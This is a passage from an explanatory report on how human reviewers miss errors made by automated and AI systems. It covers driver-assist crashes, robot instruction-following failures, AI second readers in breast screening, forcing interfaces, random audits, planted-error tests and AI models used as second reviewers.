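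Uber had removed other protections. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage. It had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking active, brought back the second operator and added a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

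### Hands-free driving and remote operators

Ordinary drivers now supervise automation too. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. BlueCruise steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash.

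The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's infotainment system. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by drugs or alcohol, was speeding and had probably been using her phone. In both cases, the driver ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, and one of them then lost control and hit the barriers. So an attentive person could at least have reacted to the hazard, although the swerves may have been the first clear sign of it.

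BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction-alert timer. The system also couldn't tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Like a record that a reviewer opened a scan, the camera could show where drivers looked but not what they noticed. The NTSB recommended better monitoring and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. Two crashes can't show how often drivers fail in this way, and in the Philadelphia crash, the effects of relying on the automation can't be separated from those of impairment.

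Some companies also have remote operators who can help their vehicles. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis of crashes after a remote operator took over a Tesla robotaxi. The four crashes with a reported speed happened at 9 mph or less, and the vehicles hit objects such as a fence and a dumpster. In two of the crashes, a safety monitor was also behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

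These were errors in remote driving. They show that an intervention can itself go wrong, but they aren't evidence that operators failed to notice a mistake by the software. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the driving software, which can accept or reject the advice. Under that arrangement, a remote worker's suggestion doesn't guarantee a correction.

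### Robots that do the usual task

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has learned to do one task in a scene and someone asks for a different one. If the robot does the familiar task anyway, they call this a counterfactual failure.

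The researchers tested three models in simulation on 50 such requests. The table shows the average results across four groups of tasks.

| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the familiar task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Here the model relies more on the image than on the words, which is the reverse of an error caused by a language prior. Fang, Feng and colleagues call this a vision shortcut. The two kinds of error still have a similar cause, because both follow what was usual in training.

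Ordinary tests can hide whether a robot is following its instructions. On a standard set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with instructions and 51.7% of the time without any, because the scene alone often indicated the task. In the one group of tasks where the scene stayed the same and only the goal changed, it succeeded 10.2% of the time without instructions.

The researchers' remedy resembles an image-removed comparison, except that it removes the instruction. The software predicts one movement with the instruction, *a*₁, and one without it, *a*₀. It then exaggerates the difference:

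**movement = a₀ + ω · (a₁ − a₀)**

When ω is 1, the result is the model's normal movement. A higher value gives the instruction more influence. With ω at 1.5 and a separate model to predict *a*₀, π0.5 completed the requested task 21.7% of the time. That is a considerable improvement, but the robot still completed the familiar task instead 36.2% of the time.

Fang, Feng and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm. In one test, they placed three identical cups in a row and deliberately skewed the training, giving the model 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the arm touched the correct one in only 20% and 30% of attempts. A robot that does the same few chores every day might learn from similarly uneven data.

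A supervisor could easily miss such an error because the robot performs the familiar task without hesitating or fumbling, and every movement would be correct if the instruction had been different. To notice the mistake, the supervisor has to keep the instruction in mind and compare it with where the arm is going.

The comparison may also become possible only very late. In an invented example, a robot arm moves at 30 centimetres per second, and its paths to two neighbouring cups look the same until the last 15 centimetres. The supervisor has half a second before the arm touches the wrong cup. If noticing, deciding and pressing a stop button take 1.5 seconds, the robot stops a second after touching the cup. That does no harm if the robot has only lifted the cup, but it may be too late if it has started to pour.

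### How well people detect robot failures

Fang, Feng and colleagues didn't test whether anyone watching the robots would have stopped them. Recent experiments with people have mostly measured expectations and trust. For example, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 112 people recruited online real results from 16 robot tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator. The average success rate was about 66%. Before watching a video of each attempt, participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, or no information.

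People trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, and they valued the descriptions of failures, which could also be useful to a supervisor. In one description, the robot might try to pick up something other than the green tea, which would look like a normal movement towards the wrong object. In another, the robot grasped a can and then stopped, which anyone would notice. A success rate of 80% doesn't distinguish between these failures or show which attempt will go wrong.

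But participants were judging whether they had enough information, which is different from catching a failure. They also had to say whether each attempt had succeeded, but the videos slowed down towards the end and they could rewind them. Someone supervising a real robot can do neither. (The researchers also ran an in-person study with an autonomous robot, but with only 14 people.)

Two other projects leave the same gap. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a trash can, and studied how different kinds of failure affected how reliable they thought the robot was. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether software, rather than people, can detect robot failures.

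The evidence for expecting supervisors to miss a robot's normal-looking errors comes mainly from flight simulators and road crashes. Supervising a robot may be easier than these cases suggest, because a robot arm may move slowly enough to leave plenty of time to intervene, and its supervisor often chose the instruction and knows what should happen. It may also be harder, because a driver can watch the road for hazards, whereas a robot doing the wrong chore may create no visible hazard until the damage is done. An experiment could settle much of this by giving people a stop button and having a robot sometimes fumble the requested task and sometimes smoothly perform a familiar task instead. The main measure would be how often people pressed the button before the action became irreversible.

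## Review designs that keep the human judgement independent

Someone supervising a moving robot can only react to what it does. But when a radiologist or programmer checks a finished output, their employer can decide when they see the AI's answer and what they have to do first. The table lists the main designs and the factors in the escape-rate formula that each is most likely to raise: *s* for checking the evidence, *d* for seeing the mismatch and *o* for acting on it.

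| Design | Mainly raises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading first, then the AI's answer | *s*, *d* | A full reading of every case |
| AI as an independent second reader | *s*, *d* | More disagreements to settle |
| Two human readers, each unaware of the other's answer | *d* | Twice the expert time |
| Interface that forces a decision or a wait | *s* | Time and irritation |
| Training on the system's known failures | *d* | New training when the software changes |
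| Warnings and accountability | *s*, *o* | Needless corrections and defensive decisions |

### Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's

In the simplest design, a radiologist reads the scan without help and records an opinion before the software shows the AI's. The radiologist may then change the first answer, but the software keeps both versions. The radiologist therefore has to commit to an answer before approving the AI's, and the AI's marks can't influence the first search. The design helps less with *o*, because the radiologist still has to decide which answer to keep when the two differ.

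In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read mammograms unaided. Four weeks later they reread the same images with their own first answers and the AI's output. They changed the category in only 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Their sensitivity for findings that experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reread the images without the AI, so some of that gain may have come from looking twice.

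The residents' steadiness is only mildly reassuring, because in most readings they had no strong reason to change their minds. In the Milan heatmap experiment, radiologists abandoned correct first readings after seeing wrong advice almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown first, so having radiologists read first may offer little protection on its own.

The design also removes much of the reason for using AI to draft reports, since the radiologist has to do a full reading anyway. And it doesn't help radiologists catch AI errors that they make too. If a radiologist overlooks a rib fracture and records a normal chest, a draft with the same error will look like confirmation.

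### The AI as an independent second reader

In breast screening, when two radiologists read a mammogram and disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, a further decision that often involves two radiologists. An AI can replace one of the first two readers. The remaining radiologist doesn't see the AI's answer, so a cancer the AI misses is no harder for them to find.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists who could see the AI's scores and marks discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out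 what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readings by | Sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI sent 21% more cases to discussion, but it led to 4% fewer recalls and found 11 more cancers. For every 100,000 women, it would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Dembrower and colleagues point out that the saving would be considerable even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading. (Lunit, which makes the AI, was among the trial's funders.)

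The AI alone would have found nearly as many cancers with about half the recalls. But 94% of the scans would never have been seen by a radiologist, and 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged but the AI missed would have gone undetected.

The extra arbitration depends heavily on local rules. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, applied a Google AI to past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, then had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and there the number of arbitrations rose by 142%. The other already arbitrated every recall, and its number rose by 22%. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. (Several of the authors work for Google.)

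### What arbitrators do with the AI's warnings

Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months, so they could also count cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round. The table shows how many of these women each pair of first readers flagged, and how many were still due for recall after arbitration.

| Cancer found later | Two humans, flagged | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, flagged | Human and AI, after arbitration |
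|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between rounds (136 women) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next round (235 women) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI roughly doubled the share of these women that the first readers flagged, but the arbitrators discarded most of the gain. In all, they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

They had some good reasons. Arbitration also removed thousands of false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of these cases, but in 24 it had marked only the cancer.

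ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists were also sceptical of the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. For women whom only one radiologist had flagged, the figures were 14.2% and 3.4%. Multiplying the two rates gives about one detected cancer for every 100 AI-only flags and one for every 200 flags from a single radiologist. So the radiologists acted on AI-only flags a third as often, although each was about twice as likely to lead to a detected cancer.

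When only the AI had flagged a scan, two of the radiologists' colleagues had already cleared it, and Dembrower et al. suggest that knowing this nudged the radiologists towards "no recall". The result therefore doesn't prove a prejudice against AI. Follow-up will show how many cancers they dismissed.

Such scepticism helps against the AI's false alarms, but not when the AI and the first radiologist both miss a cancer, because they agree and the case never reaches an arbitrator.

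### Showing the AI's answer only after the human decision

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen protected the human reading more strictly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologic staff completed the usual double reading and any arbitration for 10,889 women without seeing the AI's output. The software then showed its answer only if it recommended a recall and the staff had not. This happened for 1,345 women. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

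Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so human readers had considered recalling them and decided against it. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the extra reviews. They recalled 0.8% of the women in these short reviews and 31% of those whose reviews took two to five minutes. Longer reviews may have led to more recalls, but suspicious scans probably also took longer to review.

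In this arrangement, a patient whose cancer the AI misses is no worse off than she would be without the AI. But the extra reviews added 6% to the workload, and recalls rose by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues simulated a time-saving version that skipped the second human reading whenever neither the first reader nor the AI flagged the patient for recall. Combined with the extra reviews, this version would have cut human readings by up to 31%.

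That version saves time by skipping readings in the cases where a shared mistake would go unnoticed. In the simulation, skipping them missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. That is encouraging, but the result is based on 106 cancers and can't include any that everyone missed. The three-year follow-up isn't available yet.

### Why two readers can miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

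Most pairs of reviewers will fall in between. In the next example, 80 of 100 errors look odd and 20 match expectations. For any given error, the two reviewers have the same chance of missing it and don't influence each other.

| | Errors | Chance that each reviewer misses one | Missed by each | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 80 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Expectation-matching | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
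| All | 100 | 20% | 20 | 13 |

Together they miss 13% of the errors, more than three times the 4% that independence would give. Nearly all of those match expectations. The general formula is:

**share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors**

Here the average chance of missing an error is 0.2 and its variance across errors is 0.09, so both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, or 13%, of the errors. The reviewers never saw each other's answers, but their misses were not independent because the same errors were hard for both. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the share that every reviewer misses only to about 10%.

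A second human reader is still valuable. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, for 23% of the cancers that screening found in Norway, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the case. If the two were equally good and missed cancers independently, each would have found 87% of cancers, and together they would have missed less than 2%.

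Actual screening does worse than that. In MASAI, two readings without AI missed about 26% of cancers. Many of these would have been invisible at the time, but if only a fifth were visible, the readers together missed about 7% of the cancers they could have seen. The comparison is rough, partly because it combines two countries. MASAI's double reading was also unblinded (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*), so the first reader could influence the second.

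Blinding removes that influence, but practice varies. In the UK, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. Knowing it may matter a good deal: among Sossavi and colleagues' second readers, who could see the first reading, 62% missed a cancer that the first reader had missed, compared with 4% when the first reader had found it. (Some of that gap must arise because certain cancers are hard for anyone to see.)

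The main drawback is the labour required. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as resource-intensive at a time when radiologists are scarce, and Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall at 30%.

Hiding two reviewers' judgements from each other also achieves little if both start from the same AI draft, because the draft gives them the same expectation. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match has this weakness, since both can start from the face that the software proposed.

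A second reader with different blind spots may be more useful than another person with the same training. Of the 269 cancers found in ScreenTrustCAD, the two radiologists together missed 19, while the first radiologist and the AI together missed eight. These figures leave out cancers that all three missed. The AI was also built specifically to detect cancer, and a language model trained on radiologists' reports may share more of their blind spots.

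### Interfaces that force a decision or a delay

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the pictures it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

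Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
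| Followed the AI's mistake | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The share of right answers more than tripled when people were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. If the people who decided first started at about 49% correct and ended near 27%, they replaced almost half of their correct first answers with the AI's wrong ones. That would agree with the Milan result.

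The forcing designs made no overall difference either. Participants chose the right ingredient for 57% of the pictures with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72% without it. If those rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but it is a reason to save such interfaces for decisions where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless correction.

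Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, and they tended to perform better when the AI was wrong if they used designs they liked less. Performance on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, clearly improved only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

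A delay gives reviewers time to look at the evidence, but they may spend it on something else. Even reviewers who use the time well can miss what they would have missed alone, and the participants without AI got about half of these pictures wrong.

### Training on known failures

Reviewers who know where a system tends to fail can look there first. If a chest X-ray model often misses rib fractures, for example, the hospital could show radiologists a set of fractures the model missed and ask them to check the ribs whenever it reports a normal chest.

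The evidence that training reviewers helps is thin. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers ten practice cases and a page on the AI's performance and common failures, and those readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. But every reader had the training, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training but did not test it. In the mammography pilot, showing some participants a video about AI's pitfalls made little difference.

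Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which intervening while people made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Practice with feedback may also work better than a lecture, as it seemed to for the programmers who saw how their first solutions had performed.

A list of known failures includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it will tend to leave out those that look normal. It can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. A radiologist who concentrates on the ribs may pay less attention to the rest of the chest, just as those searching for lung nodules missed a breast mass.

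### Warnings and accountability

Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person takes almost no effort. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected more errors when they knew this, so the label is worth adding, but about four in five errors still got through.

There is less evidence that general warnings help. In the experiment on warnings about AI error, most people said they had noticed mistakes whether or not they had been warned, but noticing that a system makes mistakes is much easier than catching a particular one. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, but still missed most of the silent defects.

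If a warning appears on every output, reviewers can't use it to work out which outputs are wrong. It may make them more willing to change any answer, and then they would correct more errors but also change more correct answers to wrong ones. A warning about a specific weakness, such as "this model had no side view", gives them something to check.

Accountability gives reviewers a personal reason to check carefully. Many people in the Google survey said they checked AI output because they would have to answer for it, and participants in the maze experiments relied less on wrong answers when correct ones paid more. But rewards don't guarantee careful review. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for the whole task and offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch, yet participants still followed most of the AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestion immediately.

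The earlier example suggests that accountability will improve the checking of odd outputs first. In that example, a check takes 2 units of effort and corrects 60% of errors, and the reviewer bears only 10 of the 100 units of harm from a missed error. Suppose the employer raises the reviewer's share to 50 units. Checking an odd output with a 20% chance of error is then worth 0.20 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 units to the reviewer, well above the 2 units of effort. Checking a typical output with a 5% chance of error is worth only 1.5 units, so the reviewer still has reason to skip it.

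Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards the AI's answer, as the legal worries of two radiologists in the aneurysm study suggest. A doctor who dismisses a flag leaves a record of it, while one who misses something the AI also missed can say that the software didn't flag it either. If a hospital holds reviewers responsible only for the flags they overrule, they have little reason to look for what the AI missed.

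## Audits, planted errors and tests of the evidence

A hospital can't hold reviewers responsible for errors that nobody knows about. If a wrong report looks normal, the radiologist who approves it, the doctor who acts on it and the manager who counts complaints may all believe the review worked. To learn how many errors get through, the hospital has to recheck reports that nobody suspects, or plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers correct.

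### Random audits

In a random audit, someone rechecks a random sample of approved outputs against the evidence. The sample has to include outputs that look typical. In the worse case of the earlier effort example, 20 of the 100 odd outputs were wrong, and so were 45 of the 900 typical ones. An audit prompted by complaints, low confidence scores or strange wording would concentrate on the odd outputs and could miss most of the errors.

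*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If officials check only the cases that an AI flags, 21 jurisdictions reach the paper's target, even when the AI detects every error of the kinds it can detect. If officials also do ordinary reviews, 27 reach it, because those reviews can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but no AI can flag kinds of error it can't detect.

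Suppose that auditors recheck *n* outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean audit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. When *p* is small, the bound is approximately:

**upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If an audit of 300 outputs finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. A clean audit of only 30 outputs leaves open an error rate of about 10%, even though it may feel thorough.

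The formula assumes that auditors catch every error in their sample. If they catch only 40% and find no errors in 300 outputs, the 1% bound applies only to the errors they can catch, so the true error rate could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.4 = 2.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, they would need to check 750 outputs and find no errors, which would take 125 hours at ten minutes per output.

An auditor who starts from the approved report has the same expectations as the reviewer who approved it. It is better to read the scan without the report and compare the two afterwards. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan, such as a biopsy or the interval cancers in MASAI, is better still.

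An audit that finds errors gives only a rough estimate of the escape rate. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 reports, and reviewers correct errors in 200 and approve the other 9,800 unchanged. Auditors recheck 300 of the approved reports and find three errors, or 1%. At that rate, the approved reports contain about 98 errors, and the escape rate is about 98 ÷ (98 + 200), or 33%. But three errors in 300 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the escape rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 59%.

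A random sample can also miss a rare condition that the model always gets wrong. If one patient in 500 has the condition, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including no one with it. A hospital that worries about a particular group of patients should draw a separate sample from that group. It can't do this for a group it hasn't thought of, which is a reason to keep the general audit as well.

### Planted errors

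A random audit of a good system spends most of its time on correct outputs. With planted errors, the organisation knows where the errors are and can measure directly how many the reviewers catch. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a case that is unusual and whose correct answer is certain, such as an X-ray with a confirmed rib fracture.
2. Write the output that a reviewer would expect in an ordinary case, here a report of a normal chest, in the AI's usual style.
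3. Put it into the ordinary queue at a random point and record where it is.
4. Block the result so that nobody can act on it, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Tell the reviewer about the error afterwards, and count how many planted errors the reviewers corrected.

If reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate, the count also gives an estimate of the real errors:

**real errors present ≈ real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors caught**

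Suppose that reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted errors and find eight real ones. At that 40% catch rate, about 8 × 30 ÷ 12 = 20 real errors were present, and the reviewers missed 12. This estimate is rough because, with only 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%, which would mean between about 13 and 35 real errors.

More planted errors would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if they were easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose the organisation plants odd errors and reviewers catch 24 of the 30. It would then estimate from the same eight real errors that reviewers caught that ten were present and only two passed, when 12 actually passed. Anthropic's test of permission prompts may also understate the escape rate, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

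### False threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. Their software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. *Threat Image Projection*, an old web page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes it as a way to keep screeners attentive, evaluate them and plan their training. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

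*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real prohibited items. It compares scores from about 1.2 million projected threats, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners with higher scores did better in the covert tests, and the odds of catching the smuggled item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

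But the screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real ones. Scores on projected threats are better for comparing screeners or following changes over time than for estimating how many real threats get through.

One possible reason for the gap is that some projected threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search for threats in 600 images from an airport's system. Poorly aligned threats were easier to find, but excluding them would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

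The choice of bag mattered much more. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, while the software often projects a bomb into a nearly empty tray. An organisation that plants errors in AI reports could make the same mistake by using well-written errors in easy cases. A false "no fracture" is much easier to catch on a clear X-ray with one obvious break than on a crowded one with a faint crack.

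### Whether planting errors improves detection

Planting errors makes errors more common, so it might also counteract the prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters, sometimes adding extra displays that always contained a target. With the extra displays, students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

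The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When students searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with a similar design, students looked earlier at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. A hospital that planted only missed fractures might therefore make its radiologists better at finding fractures but no better at finding anything else.

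Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader. Volunteers searched for blurred discs that stood in for tumours, either in pairs or alone with so many planted targets that 44% of the images contained one. With the planted targets, volunteers found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without one was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiment was small and included no radiologists, but it suggests that planted errors are more useful for measuring a review than for improving it.

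### Limits in clinical work

A false report planted in a patient's record could cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. A hospital can reduce this risk by using old cases with confirmed diagnoses and filing them under test identities, so that no doctor will treat anyone based on them. Each planted case still takes time away from a real patient, so the number has to stay small.

Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted cases because, they wrote, clinics could not deceive professional radiologists. But Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms into a working clinic and nobody reported recognising one, so concealment is possible in practice, though harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. A reasonable compromise is to tell radiologists that planted cases exist and roughly how common they are, but not which ones.

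Hospitals should be wary of using planted-error results to judge individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per airport screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the threats were difficult enough. The recommended minimum is 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching it took 214 threats on average. If the airport figures apply to radiology, a radiologist would have to read more than 21,000 reports to encounter 214 planted errors at a rate of one per 100 reports. A department can get a useful figure much sooner by pooling its results.

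Planted errors can also make reviewers take real ones less seriously. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projected threat. A radiologist who suspected an error in a draft might likewise dismiss it after learning that the hospital hadn't planted it. The hospital should therefore reveal which errors it planted only after the radiologist has made a final decision on the report.

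### Testing an answer against the evidence

Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image can help decide which outputs a person should check. In the basic version, the software sends the reviewer any answer that doesn't change, but in screening this would flag nearly every scan. Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a trained confidence score from such comparisons, and on average it outperformed all seven methods they tested it against. They measured how well the score predicted wrong answers, but not whether people corrected more errors when they received the low-scoring answers.

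A developer could reduce this problem by testing each kind of statement in advance. Suppose the developer takes 50 X-rays with confirmed rib fractures and makes copies in which the ribs look whole. The model writes "bones intact" for all 50 copies, but also for 45 of the originals. If 2% of patients have a rib fracture, then reading "bones intact" lowers the probability of one only to 1.8%. The hospital should treat that sentence as if nobody had looked at the ribs, and have a person check them every time. Statements that change reliably when the image changes could get a lighter check. (The figures are invented, and edited images may be easier or harder for a model than real ones.)

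The software can also ask the reviewer a specific question about the image before it shows the AI's answer. It would ask the clerk with the Canadian invoice, "Which currency does the invoice give?" The clerk opens the invoice and types "CAD". The software compares this with the "USD" in the payment form and blocks the payment until somebody resolves the difference, so the clerk doesn't have to notice the mismatch or decide whether to report it.

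A narrow question takes much less time than a full unaided reading. It probably also directs attention, since radiologists rarely missed the breast mass when they were looking for a broad range of abnormalities. The wording matters, because "Is the invoice in US dollars?" is easy to answer with a quick yes. Even a clerk who has to type the currency may enter "USD" without looking after typing it many times before. The question helps only with what it asks about, so it should cover details on which the model is known to follow its priors.

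Another option is to require a pointer from each claim in the draft to its supporting evidence, such as a region of the scan or a line in the record. A claim without a valid pointer, like the one about chest depth that needed a side view, goes back for checking.

To help reviewers catch omissions, the draft needs to list what the model looked for and didn't find. An entry such as "Rib fracture: not seen" gives the reviewer a claim to check. The list should also distinguish "not seen" from "could not be judged", for example because there was no side view. But a language model is trained on many reports that end with a list of normal findings, so it can easily write such a list without using the image. Each entry should therefore link to the relevant part of the scan, and the developer should test it with altered images, like any other statement.

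### AI models as second reviewers

A second AI model can recheck every output, including the typical ones that people skim. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested this kind of checking by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so different systems often missed different errors.

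The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, but it suggests that a second model may not notice what a draft leaves out. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error, and combining several systems also combines their false alarms.

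Subtle errors are harder for AI reviewers to catch, as they are for people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the most subtle errors, while the weakest system missed most errors even when they were blatant. A company that wants to use a second model as a reviewer therefore has to test that model, preferably with errors that resemble its own system's mistakes.

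These papers contained text errors, so the results don't show whether two models share the same visual priors. PriVE-Bench provides some evidence that they do. On average, its eight models followed the prior on about 78% of the edited counting images. Two models that each follow the prior on 78% of the images must both follow it on at least 56% of them (78 + 78 − 100), so the second would repeat at least 72% of the first one's prior-driven errors (56 ÷ 78). PriVE-Bench is a stress test and its models differed from one another, but a second model of the same kind is clearly not an independent check on such errors.

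A model can also defer to another tool, much as people do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automated analyser. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and more than 16,000 audits.

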